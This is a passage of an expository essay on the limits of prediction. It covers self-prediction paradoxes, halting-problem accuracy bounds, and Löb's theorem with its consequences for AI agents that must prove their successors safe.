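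$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\gamma} \max_{x}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y f_\gamma(\Gamma) \mid X = x\,\right],$$

where $f_\gamma(\Gamma)$ is the correct answer to "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" A device that is always right has accuracy 1, and one that tosses a coin has accuracy 0. Being right 90% of the time gives 0.8.

If the target is the device's own conclusion, the question "Is $Y$ equal to 1?" contributes 1 and the negated question contributes −1, so the accuracy is exactly 0 whatever the setups and probabilities. Answering by coin toss would also score 0, but the device is always right about the first question and always wrong about the second.

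For other targets, the definition doesn't cap accuracy below 1. Even the theorem about two distinguishable devices rules out almost nothing once small errors are allowed. Its contradiction arises in histories that combine two clashing setups, and distinguishability requires only that such histories be possible, however unlikely. Wolpert constructs a pair of devices, each with two setups, whose accuracies about each other can be made arbitrarily close to 1. If one combination of setups occurs 94% of the time and the other three occur 2% of the time each, both accuracies are about 0.98.

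A real bound returns if the two setups are statistically independent. When each device has two setups, chosen independently and with equal chances, Wolpert proves that

$$\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Both devices can reach ½, for instance by being always right about one question and guessing at the other, which means 75% right answers on average. A short calculation gives a sharper bound. Let $m_{ij}$ be the average of $Y_1 Y_2$ when the first device has setup $i$ and the second has setup $j$. Then

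$$\varepsilon_1 = \frac{|(m_{11} - m_{22}) + (m_{12} - m_{21})|}{4}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{|(m_{11} - m_{22}) - (m_{12} - m_{21})|}{4}.$$

The sum $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ is half the larger of $|m_{11} - m_{22}|$ and $|m_{12} - m_{21}|$. Neither difference can exceed 2, so $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \le 1$. If one device predicts the other perfectly, the second predicts the first no better than chance. This bound applies to devices that try to predict each other and does not limit forecasts about something that isn't predicting the forecaster.

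### Telling an agent what it will do

Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about agents who learn of forecasts about themselves. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács traces the argument to two articles Karl Popper published in 1950. In this account, Popper based the impossibility of self-prediction partly on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He also argued, on more physical grounds, that once a system receives information from its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The two then form a single system, and the predictor has to forecast itself. Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is not deterministic.

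Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. As Takács describes it, he supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that a computer could predict a person's behaviour from a complete account of their brain. If the person then learns of the prediction, their brain changes and the computer's account is out of date. In 1965, Michael Scriven considered a person or robot that wants to prove the predictor wrong. For example, a person who is told that they will order paella orders something else.

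MacKay's argument proves less than it seems to. A changed brain can still make the same choice, and people who hear that they are about to have coffee often go on to have it. The computer can also allow for the effect of its announcement before making it. Wolpert raises this objection to MacKay, pointing out that control engineers have long had methods for planning that take into account what a decision-maker will learn along the way. Scriven's diner is a harder case. A good enough computer can predict that the diner will have soup if it announces paella, and paella if it announces soup. Even a complete account of how the diner will respond doesn't help, because neither announcement would be true.

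Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that this is no mystery. His example is a row of five falling dominoes with a heavy block near the end. In one slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the other, it leaves the domino free to fall. The predictor must announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the first slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the second. Every announcement is false, although anyone who can see the block can predict what the dominoes will do. The task amounts to placing the block so that a propped-up domino falls or a free one stays standing, which is unsurprisingly impossible. It is like having to choose a number $x_p$ such that $x = x_p$ when the system obeys $x = 1 + x_p$. Syrakos concludes that the example does not count against determinism, and that one merely cannot predict something while acting so as to falsify the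 prediction.

His diagnosis fits the dominoes, where the predictor moves the block, but not the contrarian program, which runs its own copy of the predictor and so doesn't need anyone to announce the prediction. Syrakos dismisses the comparison with the halting problem because that problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas determinism implies only that one can work out a system's state after a given time. He is right about the halting problem, but the contrarian program also works within a fixed time.

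### Prediction by a second party

According to Takács, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox needs a predictor inside the physical universe, a forecast that reaches the agent, and an agent disposed to defy it. There is no paradox if, for example, someone mails Jacob a prediction of his vote and he reads it only after voting. He may then find that it was right. Scott Aaronson made the same point in 2013, writing that such arguments don't rule out a second party predicting the agent in secret.

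Victor Gijsbers replied that secrecy and distance are not enough to protect a prediction. In Takács's account of his argument, even a demon outside the universe would need some procedure for calculating the future from the initial state and the laws. A machine inside the universe that can carry out the same procedure can then do the opposite of what the demon predicts, just as the contrarian program does with a forecast locked in a safe. If Jacob wanted to prove his neighbour wrong, the letter would be safe only if he did not know how the neighbour judges him or had no time to find out before the vote, though the neighbour would not have to be cleverer than Jacob in general.

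Takács goes much further than any of these replies, claiming that no physical agent can predict its own future states, that this refutes "scientific determinism", and that it thereby removes an obstacle to free will. In the central example, Peter reads a correct forecast of his own decision on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the forecast may become obsolete, and Takács concludes that Peter cannot know in advance what he will do. That conclusion requires that the forecast must become obsolete, but the premises show only that it may. MacKay's argument has the same gap.

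Takács makes a larger mistake in inferring from Turing's proof that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor. The proof shows that each predictor fails on some system, but that system can differ from one predictor to another. Takács's own first theorem allows that a forecast about a separate, independent agent may be correct.

The claim about determinism depends partly on definition. Takács uses "scientific determinism" to mean that a predictor inside the universe could calculate every event in advance. The contrarian program refutes that, but not the more usual thesis that earlier states and the laws fix later states. Takács also takes free will to require acts that no predictor could calculate in advance. Jacob's neighbour correctly forecasts Jacob's act in a sealed letter, so that act does not meet the requirement.

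## What exact self-prediction costs, and how often a cheaper predictor is right

A deterministic computer with $n$ bits of memory and no input has at most $2^n$ possible states, and each state determines the next. So within $2^n$ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. Simulating it for $2^n$ steps therefore reveals everything it will ever do. This solves the halting problem for every machine that anyone could build, although no program can solve it for machines with unlimited memory.

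This solution is rarely useful. A machine with 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the text of Counter alone takes 1,600 bits at eight bits per character. For real machines, the obstacle to exact prediction is the time and memory it requires.

### How fast a forecast can be

No predictor can correctly forecast the output of every program that finishes within 1,000,000 steps if it never takes more than 900,000 steps to do so. Suppose a predictor P could. The contrarian program for P runs P on the contrarian program itself, then outputs something other than what P forecast. If it spends 1,000 steps on everything except its call to P, it finishes within 901,000 steps, so P must forecast its output correctly, which contradicts how the program was built.

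The same calculation works for any time limit on P up to 999,000 steps. In general, if P is right about every program that finishes within $T$ steps, and the contrarian program adds $c$ steps, then P must take more than $T - c$ steps on at least one program. Simulating a program takes about as long as running it, or somewhat longer, so for the hardest programs no method is much faster than running them.

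This bound counts steps on a single kind of machine. A predictor on a computer ten times as fast can finish well before the program it predicts, and the program cannot run the same predictor on its own hardware before its deadline. A system that predicts itself lacks this advantage because its prediction and its action run on the same hardware.

The bound also applies only to predictors that cover every program. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 does a million additions, but a predictor that recognises the task can multiply 500,000 by 1,000,001 to get 500,000,500,000 almost at once.

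The general version of this argument is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 and which Fred Hennie and Stearns sharpened a year later. It concerns yes/no questions about texts of length $n$ and Turing machines with any fixed number of tapes. Let $f$ be a function that a machine can compute within about $f(n)$ steps, so that it can serve as a clock, and let $g$ be a function that grows more slowly, in the sense that

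$$\frac{g(n)\log g(n)}{f(n)} \to 0.$$

Then there is a question that some machine decides within a constant multiple of $f(n)$ steps but no machine decides within any constant multiple of $g(n)$ steps. For example, machines can decide some questions in a number of steps proportional to $n^3$ that no machine can decide in a number proportional to $n^2$.

The proof uses a contrarian machine with a clock. It takes the text of any machine M, simulates M on that text for as long as the clock allows, and returns the opposite of M's answer. If M decided the same question within the shorter limit, adding enough blanks to M's text would give the simulation time to finish, and the two machines would then give opposite answers. The logarithm comes from the extra steps needed to simulate a machine with many tapes on a machine with a fixed number. The example with 901,000 steps avoids those extra steps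 because its contrarian program contains P and runs it directly.

### A run that contains itself

Running a system always shows correctly what it does, but only as it happens, so the result is never a forecast. Simulating the system on its own hardware is no faster. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) uses this fact to show that no finished run can contain both a complete simulation of itself and any other work. Suppose a run took $T$ steps, with 100 spent on other work and the rest on the simulation. The simulation alone would take at least $T$ steps, so $T$ would have to be at least $T + 100$, which is impossible for a finite number.

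A program that attempts this never finishes, because each copy starts its own simulation, as happened with the predictor that had no step limit. Svozil describes the regress as having to predict oneself predicting oneself. He notes that Popper called it the paradox of Tristram Shandy, after the hero of a novel who takes a year to write down the first day of his life.

A time limit ends the regress, but it also stops every simulated copy before the end of the program, so there is no forecast. Suppose simulation makes everything ten times slower, and a program spends 1,000,000 steps simulating itself. The first copy runs for 100,000 steps, the copy inside it for 10,000, and the sixth copy for only one.

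Forecasts that skip steps escape this argument, like that of the program that announces a 0 and then prints it.

Valmari also derives from it a lower limit on the length of predictors. Suppose a halting test is never wrong but may return "I don't know", and that it settles every program of up to $n$ characters. One can then write a program that goes through all texts in order of length, applies the test to each, and simulates those the test classifies as halting. The program stops at the first "I don't know", which it must eventually reach because no test settles every case. By then it has simulated every halting program of up to $n$ characters. It cannot have simulated itself, so it must be longer than $n$ characters. Apart from the test, it contains only a fixed amount of text, so the test must have at least $n - e$ characters, where $e$ depends only on the programming language. A test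 that settles all programs of up to a million characters must therefore be at least about a million characters long.

### How much of its own state a machine can store

A separate, uncompressed copy of the whole state of an $n$-bit machine takes $n$ bits, which fills the memory and leaves no room for a program to use the copy. If the machine reserves only part of its memory for a record of its state, there are fewer possible records than states. An eight-bit machine that reserves four bits for the record has 256 states but only 16 possible records, so an average of 16 states share each record.

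A machine with $n$ bits of memory also lacks the space to simulate itself for $2^n$ steps, because the simulated state takes $n$ bits and the step counter takes about $n$ more. The contrarian argument also applies to memory. If P is right about every program that fits into $n$ bits, then P and the few bits that the contrarian program adds must together need more than $n$ bits.

Compression helps when the state has a pattern. If a 1,000-bit machine is designed so that the second half of its memory always repeats the first, either half is an exact record of the whole. But only $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ conceivable states have this pattern, and compressible states are rare whatever the pattern. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ binary strings are more than ten bits shorter than $n$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand $n$-bit states has a description that saves more than ten bits.

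However, the states that programs actually pass through are not typical. Counter's text and the number of steps taken so far are short together, and they determine its entire state. Storing only these saves memory but takes more time, because anyone who wants the full state has to rerun the program up to that step.

Thomas Breuer proved a related result about physical measurement in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). An observer uses an instrument to measure the exact state of a system that contains them both. Because the instrument is only part of the system, at least two different states of the system leave the instrument in the same condition, so its reading cannot distinguish them. Breuer concluded that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it develops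 deterministically or by chance. The theorem concerns complete states, so a thermometer can still measure the temperature of the room it hangs in.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. Alexei could in principle keep a complete model of the game in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same parts, so any model she has of it must leave out detail, and it must also cover Emmy herself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this undermines a common assumption in theories of rational learning, that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

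Chaotic systems add a cost in precision. If an initial error $\epsilon$ grows like $C\epsilon e^{\lambda t}$, forecasts stay within a tolerance $\delta$ until about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ per day and an initial error of one thousandth of the tolerance, forecasts remain useful for 6.9 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only another 6.9 days.

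Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines this formula with Gödel's and Turing's results. The main claim is that an agent cannot work out by reasoning, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictor is accurate. Ganguly gives only a proof sketch. Its decisive step relies on a relation with the halting problem, but Ganguly does not construct an environment in which the length of the accurate period would reveal whether a given program stops. Without that construction the claim remains a conjecture, though it may well hold for a method that has to work in every environment. Even if it is true, an agent in one environment could estimate how far ahead it predicts well by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

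### A machine model in which almost every case is easy

These computational demands all apply to a predictor that has to be right every time. For the halting problem, a fast predictor that may occasionally be wrong can be right surprisingly often. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study Turing machines whose tape has a left edge and continues without end to the right. A program with $n$ states has $2n$ instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, 0 or 1, that the head may be reading. Each instruction fixes the symbol to write, a move left or right, and the next state or a halt, which gives $4(n+1)$ possibilities. There are therefore $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ programs with $n$ states. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as a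 halt.

A randomly chosen program with very many states will nearly always enter new states in its first steps. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the edge eventually falls off with probability 1. The head falls off at the first step in half of programs and within 100 steps in about 92%, provided the programs have enough states. Hamkins and Miasnikov's test runs a program for at most $n$ steps to see whether the head falls off or the program halts before any state repeats. As $n$ grows, the share of programs that the test settles approaches 100%. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if a program can settle a share of cases approaching 100% and a program can also recognise those cases.

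This success has little to do with understanding programs. Nearly every head falls off the tape, so the share of programs that halt approaches zero, and a predictor that always answers "does not halt" without reading the program would also be right almost every time.

If the tape extends in both directions, the head cannot fall off and the argument fails. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still describe the two-way case as an open question. Hamkins and Miasnikov can guarantee only a smaller share there. A program without any instruction to halt never halts, and the share of such programs is

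$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n} \to \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

Valmari speaks of "an anomaly stealing the result" when a proof succeeds for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. He invents a version of C++ in which a program runs normally only if its first half is blank, and otherwise stops immediately. One can still write every C++ program in this language, but nearly all programs in it stop immediately, so halting is easy to predict.

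Syntax errors have a similar effect. *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, examines BF, a language with eight characters, two of which are brackets that have to match. Correct programs make up 6 of the 8 one-character texts, 37 of the 64 two-character texts, and 234 of the 512 three-character texts, or 46%. This share falls towards zero as the texts get longer, so if a faulty text counts as a program that never halts, "never halts" is again the right answer nearly every time.

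### Error rates that cannot fall to zero

Köhler and colleagues therefore count only the correct BF programs, and the result changes. A BF program starts with a 0 in its current memory cell, and a bracketed loop does not run when the cell holds a 0, so adding a loop with arbitrary contents in front of a program does not change what the program does. For a program with $m$ characters, the equivalent programs made this way are at least one in $8^{m+2}$ of the correct programs at every length from $m + 2$ upwards. Köhler and colleagues call a system of programs dense if, for every computable function, the programs that compute it make up at least some fixed positive share of the programs, however long the programs get.

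Valmari shows that a halting test's error rate cannot approach zero in a dense system. Let $q$ be the program from the textbook proof of the halting theorem, which does the opposite of the test's answer, and let $r$ be any program that stops on exactly the same inputs as $q$. If the test's answer is that $r$ stops on its own text, then $q$ runs forever on that text, and so does $r$. If the answer is that $r$ runs forever, then $q$ stops, and so does $r$. The test is therefore wrong about every such $r$, and a dense system has many of them.

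The guaranteed error rate can be tiny, though. If $q$ has 100 characters, the loops in BF guarantee only about one error in $10^{92}$ programs. A better test will usually be longer, which makes its $q$ longer and the guaranteed error rate lower. So this argument alone does not rule out a series of tests with ever lower error rates.

For dense systems, Köhler and colleagues settled how accurately a test can predict whether a given program halts on a given input. They proved that there is one positive error rate that every test reaches or exceeds at infinitely many lengths. They also proved that for any positive error rate, however small, some test does at least that well at infinitely many other lengths. The error rate of a good enough test therefore keeps rising and falling as the length grows, without converging.

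The tests with low error rates rely on a guess about how many programs halt. Suppose the aim is an error of at most 1%. At each length, the share of cases that halt is within one percentage point of one of the values 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. There are only 101 values, so at least one of them must be close at infinitely many lengths. A test using that value runs all cases of a given length in parallel until that share has halted, then answers "halts" for those and "does not halt" for the rest. The proof does not establish which value is right or at which lengths it works, and the waiting time can exceed any practical limit.

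Bienvenu and colleagues find the same pattern by measuring information instead of using a contrarian program. They consider programming systems whose shortest descriptions are at most a fixed number of bits longer than those of any other system. Let $H_n$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that stop. Someone who knows $n$ and $H_n$ can run all these programs side by side until $H_n$ of them have stopped, collect the outputs, and pick a text that none of them prints. If $H_n$ had a description much shorter than $n$ bits, that description would yield a program of at most $n$ bits that prints this text, which is a contradiction. So describing $H_n$ takes about $n$ bits.

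Now suppose that a predictor is wrong about no more than one in $2^d$ of the programs. Counting how often it answers "stops" gives $H_n$ with an error of about $2^{n-d}$, and a correction of about $n - d$ bits makes the count exact. The predictor's text, the correction and a few bits to specify $d$ together describe $H_n$, so they must come to about $n$ bits. It follows that

$$d - O(\log d) \le \text{length of the predictor in bits} + \text{constant}.$$

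Halving the error rate at all lengths therefore requires a predictor at least about one bit longer. For a 1,000-bit predictor, this bound would permit an error rate close to $2^{-1000}$.

Bienvenu and colleagues also derive an error rate that no predictor can stay below forever. Their proof uses lengths $n$ whose binary digits begin with an encoding of the predictor, so the predictor's text can be read from $n$. If the shortest such encoding has 1,000 bits, $n$ is at least $2^{999}$, and the programs involved may be more than $10^{300}$ bits long. Both results still hold if the predictor can toss coins. The theorems hold without exception, but their proofs imply almost nothing about programs short enough to exist.

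### Predictors that may answer "don't know"

A predictor can avoid all errors if it may abstain. Valmari gives an example that simulates a program for up to $9^{9^n}$ steps, where $n$ is the combined length of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program stops in that time, "no" if the program returns to an earlier state, and "I don't know" otherwise. For $n = 2$, the limit is already about $2 \times 10^{77}$ steps.

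Every such test answers "I don't know" for infinitely many programs. Adding the correct answer for one of them improves the test, but the new test still answers "I don't know" for some other program, so it can always be improved again. Replacing every "I don't know" with "no" never reduces the number of right answers, but it removes the guarantee that every answer is right.

How rarely a test can abstain again depends on the programming system. Valmari recounts that in 1974 Nancy Lynch found one numbered list of all programs on which every test abstains for a share of programs that approaches 100%, and another on which some test abstains for a share that approaches zero. Such extremes require lists with a lot of filler. If no program's number is much larger than necessary, some test settles at least a fixed positive share of the programs, and every test eventually leaves at least a fixed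 positive share unsettled.

Bienvenu and colleagues show that the result can vary even among compact systems. In some of them, the programs of each length that stop come before all the others in alphabetical order. A predictor with a good estimate of the share that stop can answer "stops" for the beginning of the list and "never stops" for the end, and abstain only in a narrow band between them. At suitable lengths, such predictors can make the unanswered share arbitrarily small without any errors. In other systems, a machine can translate programs from any programming language into the system's own by adding a fixed number of bits. There, every predictor that is never wrong leaves at least a certain share unanswered at all large lengths.

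One compromise is to run the program for a long time and, if it is still running, answer "never stops" and accept a small risk of being wrong. Calude and Desfontaines (2014), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, prove that a program that stops late stops at a time that has an unusually short description. Few large numbers have such a description, so most late times are ruled out as stopping times. They use this to build an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever its user interrupts it, and show that their time limit is the best possible. Any percentage for the remaining risk still depends on how one weights the running times. Valmari discusses an earlier result in which late stops are improbable simply because late times are given little weight.

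No total predictor for programs that print 0 or 1 can abstain exactly when it would otherwise be wrong. If one could, it could be changed to give the opposite digit instead of abstaining, and it would then be right about every program, which the contrarian program rules out. So a predictor that abstains often enough to avoid every error must also abstain on some programs that it would have got right.

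### Why the theorems set no percentage

Even for the same programs in the same language, the achievable accuracy depends on the question. Valmari considers languages in which the computer ignores everything after the end of a program, so any text can follow it. Most long texts then consist of a short program followed by ignored text. If the question is whether a program stops when given no input, a table of answers for all short programs gives the right answer for nearly all programs. For any failure rate above zero, some table achieves it at every length, although no general method exists for filling in the table.

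In these languages, it is harder to predict whether a program stops when it is given its own text. The table no longer works because the appended text, though still not part of the program, is now part of the input, so two copies of the same program with different appended text may behave differently. Valmari proves that there is a positive failure rate that every test reaches or exceeds at infinitely many lengths.

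Programs that people write for a purpose differ from programs picked at random. Microsoft's T2 prover, for example, could automatically prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. Neither the favourable results for one-way tapes nor the error rates for dense systems predict how well such a tool will do, because both treat every program of a given size as equally likely.

For a system that receives forecasts about itself, accuracy depends as well on how often it reacts to them and in which direction. Suppose it contradicts a share $c$ of the forecasts and follows a share $k$ of them regardless of what they are, and the predictor is right about a share $a$ of the rest. The overall accuracy is then

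$$k + a(1 - c - k).$$

If the system contradicts 10 of 1,000 forecasts and follows 100, and the predictor gets 90% of the other 890 right, it is right 901 times. If the system contradicts 500 and follows none, and the predictor still gets 90% of the rest right, it is right 450 times. The diagonal argument proves only that some program makes $c$, the share of forecasts contradicted, equal to 1. For a particular system, $c$, the share followed ($k$) and the predictor's accuracy on the rest ($a$) have to be measured.

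## Why a reasoner cannot prove its own proofs reliable

One can prove that Counter never prints a number below 8 without working out what it does print. A system that cannot predict its own actions might rely on this kind of knowledge and act only after proving that an action meets some standard, such as safety. This approach depends entirely on the system's proofs being reliable, but Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal theory containing Peano arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

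### Three conditions on provability

Let $T$ be such a theory. "There is a number that codes a proof of $A$ in $T$" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate to $\Box A$. Löb's theorem follows from three facts about $\Box$, known as the derivability conditions. With an arrow for "if … then", they are:

1. If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
2. $T$ proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
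3. $T$ proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

Condition 1 means that whenever $A$ has a proof, $T$ can prove that $A$ has one, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Condition 2 means that $T$ can prove that a proof of "if $A$ then $B$" followed by a proof of $A$ needs only one more line to become a proof of $B$. Condition 3 means that $T$ can prove condition 1 itself, namely that if $A$ has a proof, then $T$ can prove that $A$ has one. This condition is the hardest to establish, because the general argument about checking proofs has to be carried out in arithmetic.

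The conditions do not include $A \to \Box A$. A sentence about twin primes, for example, might be true without having a proof in $T$.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Take any sentence $\varphi$ and suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence $L$ for which $T$ proves

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi).$$

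A common paraphrase of $L$ is "if I am provable, then $\varphi$". The theory then proves each of the following:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$ | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | $\Box(L \to (\Box L \to \varphi))$ | line 1, condition 1 |
| 3 | $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to \varphi)$ | line 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$ | line 3, condition 2 |
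| 5 | $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$ | condition 3 |
| 6 | $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box L \to \varphi$ | line 6 and the supposition |
| 8 | $L$ | line 7, diagonal lemma |
| 9 | $\Box L$ | line 8, condition 1 |
| 10 | $\varphi$ | lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any $\varphi$. Line 7 is the first to use the supposition, and three lines later $T$ has proved $\varphi$. So if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, it also proves $\varphi$.

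The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves $\varphi$ also proves "if $\psi$, then $\varphi$" for every sentence $\psi$. $T$ therefore proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for exactly those sentences $\varphi$ that it proves. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if the twin prime conjecture is provable, it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which $\varphi$ is a contradiction, such as $0 = 1$. Since $T$ refutes $0 = 1$, the sentence $\Box(0 = 1) \to 0 = 1$ is equivalent to "$0 = 1$ is not provable", which expresses the consistency of $T$. If $T$ proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove $0 = 1$. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

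### What others can prove about the theory

None of this makes $T$ unreliable. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers, and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so everything it proves is true. Logicians call such a theory *sound*. One can turn this argument into a formal proof using the usual axioms of set theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, did something similar with HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They implemented the principle "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" by assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. With this assumption they built a model of the logic inside the logic itself. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, and they made sure that $\varphi$ means the same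 inside the model as outside it. Adding the assumption to the logic gives a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own soundness either.

A consistency proof within $T$ would do little to reassure someone who doubts $T$, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. This limit matters more when a system needs "what this theory proves is true" as a step in a longer argument, as it does when deciding whether to build another system like itself.

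### An agent that must approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call such agents "tiling" because each one repeats the pattern of the last. They found that Löb's theorem creates a problem for the most straightforward way to define tiling agents, and they named this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

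Suppose an agent takes an action $b$ only after proving $\text{Safe}(b)$ in $T$, where $\text{Safe}(b)$ means that everything that follows from $b$, including what later agents do, meets the standard. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove in $T$ that if the successor does $b$, then $\Box\text{Safe}(b)$. But to approve the successor, the agent must prove that if the successor does $b$, then $\text{Safe}(b)$.

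The missing step is $\Box\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$ for every action $b$ that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If $T$ proved it for every action, $T$ would prove every action safe, including flooding the control room.

The agent could still approve a successor with few options. If the successor will only set a valve to one of 1,000 positions, the agent can try to prove each position safe in advance. If it succeeds, it does not need the successor's proofs. This stops working when the successor will meet situations the agent cannot list, or will find actions the agent would not have thought of.

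In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot work out in detail what a much cleverer character would do. The agent therefore has to rely on some general property of its successor, and the obvious candidate is that the successor acts only on proofs. An agent that merely continues to run faces the same problem, because it has to decide whether what it later proves will be true.

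The obstacle arises even when a machine delegates to an assistant no more intelligent than itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may take some action once it has established a sentence $A$. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $A$ is provable ($\Box A$) but cannot infer $A$. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. In another of Weaver's cases, the machine has a short proof that $A$ is provable, but the proof of $A$ is too long for anyone to write out.

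### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ add to $T_0$ the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, expressed as all sentences of the form $\Box_0\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\Box_0$ stands for provability in $T_0$. Let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and $T_3$ the same assumption about $T_2$.

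An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because it can prove that the successor acts only on proofs in $T_2$ and it assumes that whatever $T_2$ proves is true. In the same way, the successor can approve an agent that uses $T_1$, and that agent can approve one that uses $T_0$. The last agent can still act on its own proofs, but it has no added assumption that would let it approve another agent that uses $T_0$, so the three added assumptions allow only three handovers.

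Further assumptions are easy to justify. Anyone who believes that $T_0$ is sound should also believe that $T_1$ is, since the added assumption is then true, and the same goes for $T_{1000}$. If engineers expect to replace a system ten times, a chain like this could serve them well. It is still unsatisfactory because it limits the number of replacements for reasons unrelated to danger, and the thousandth successor may be as safe as the first. Each successor is also logically weaker than its predecessor. For example, $T_1$ proves that $T_0$ is consistent, but $T_0$ does not.

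Combining all the theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ into one does not remove the limit. An agent with the combined theory can approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, so it can wait until the first handover to choose how many more can follow. If it then chooses $T_{1000000}$, only a million more handovers are possible.

Benja Fallenstein proposed a way around the countdown called parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. In a simple version, the theory $U$ contains Peano arithmetic and a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. For every formula $\varphi$, it also has the axiom

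$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } U \text{ proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

The axioms can mention provability in $U$ itself for the same reason that a program can use its own text. Each agent takes an action only if $U$ proves that the action keeps everything safe for the next $\kappa$ steps. Suppose that building a successor takes one safe step. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If $\kappa$ is larger, the axiom turns the successor's proof about $\kappa$ steps into a guarantee for $\kappa - 1$ steps, and the building step brings the total to $\kappa$. So the agent can prove in $U$ that building the successor meets its safety requirement, and the successor can use the same theory to justify building its own successor.

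The axioms of $U$ are true whichever whole number $\kappa$ stands for. If $\kappa$ is 0, the added axioms have nothing to apply to. If they are true when $\kappa$ is 5, everything $U$ proves is true for 5, which is what the axioms require when $\kappa$ is 6. Someone outside can therefore conclude that the agents stay safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot conclude this, because $U$ does not prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0. As far as they can prove, the guarantee might cover no steps. The method also suits prohibitions better than tasks, since an agent that has to do something eventually could leave it to its successor, which could do the same.

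Fallenstein and Kumar extend their construction to a related technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. To do this, they have to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals instead of a single large cardinal.

### Replacing "true" with "assertible"

Weaver changes the conditions under which a machine may act and leaves the theory's proofs as they are. An easy change is to let the machine take an action after proving $\Box A$ whenever proving $A$ would permit that action. This covers the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out, but Weaver shows that it is not enough. The machine might prove "$A$ or $\Box A$" without having a proof of either half alone, even though a proof of either half would permit the action.

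Another difficulty is that a machine can prove that it can prove every case of a rule and still be unable to prove the rule. Let $C(g)$ be the sentence "$g$ does not code a proof of $0 = 1$". If $g$ does not code such a proof, a finite check proves $C(g)$. If it does, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything, including $C(g)$. $T$ can carry out this argument, so it proves "for every $g$, $C(g)$ is provable". But "for every $g$, $C(g)$" says that $T$ is consistent, which $T$ cannot prove.

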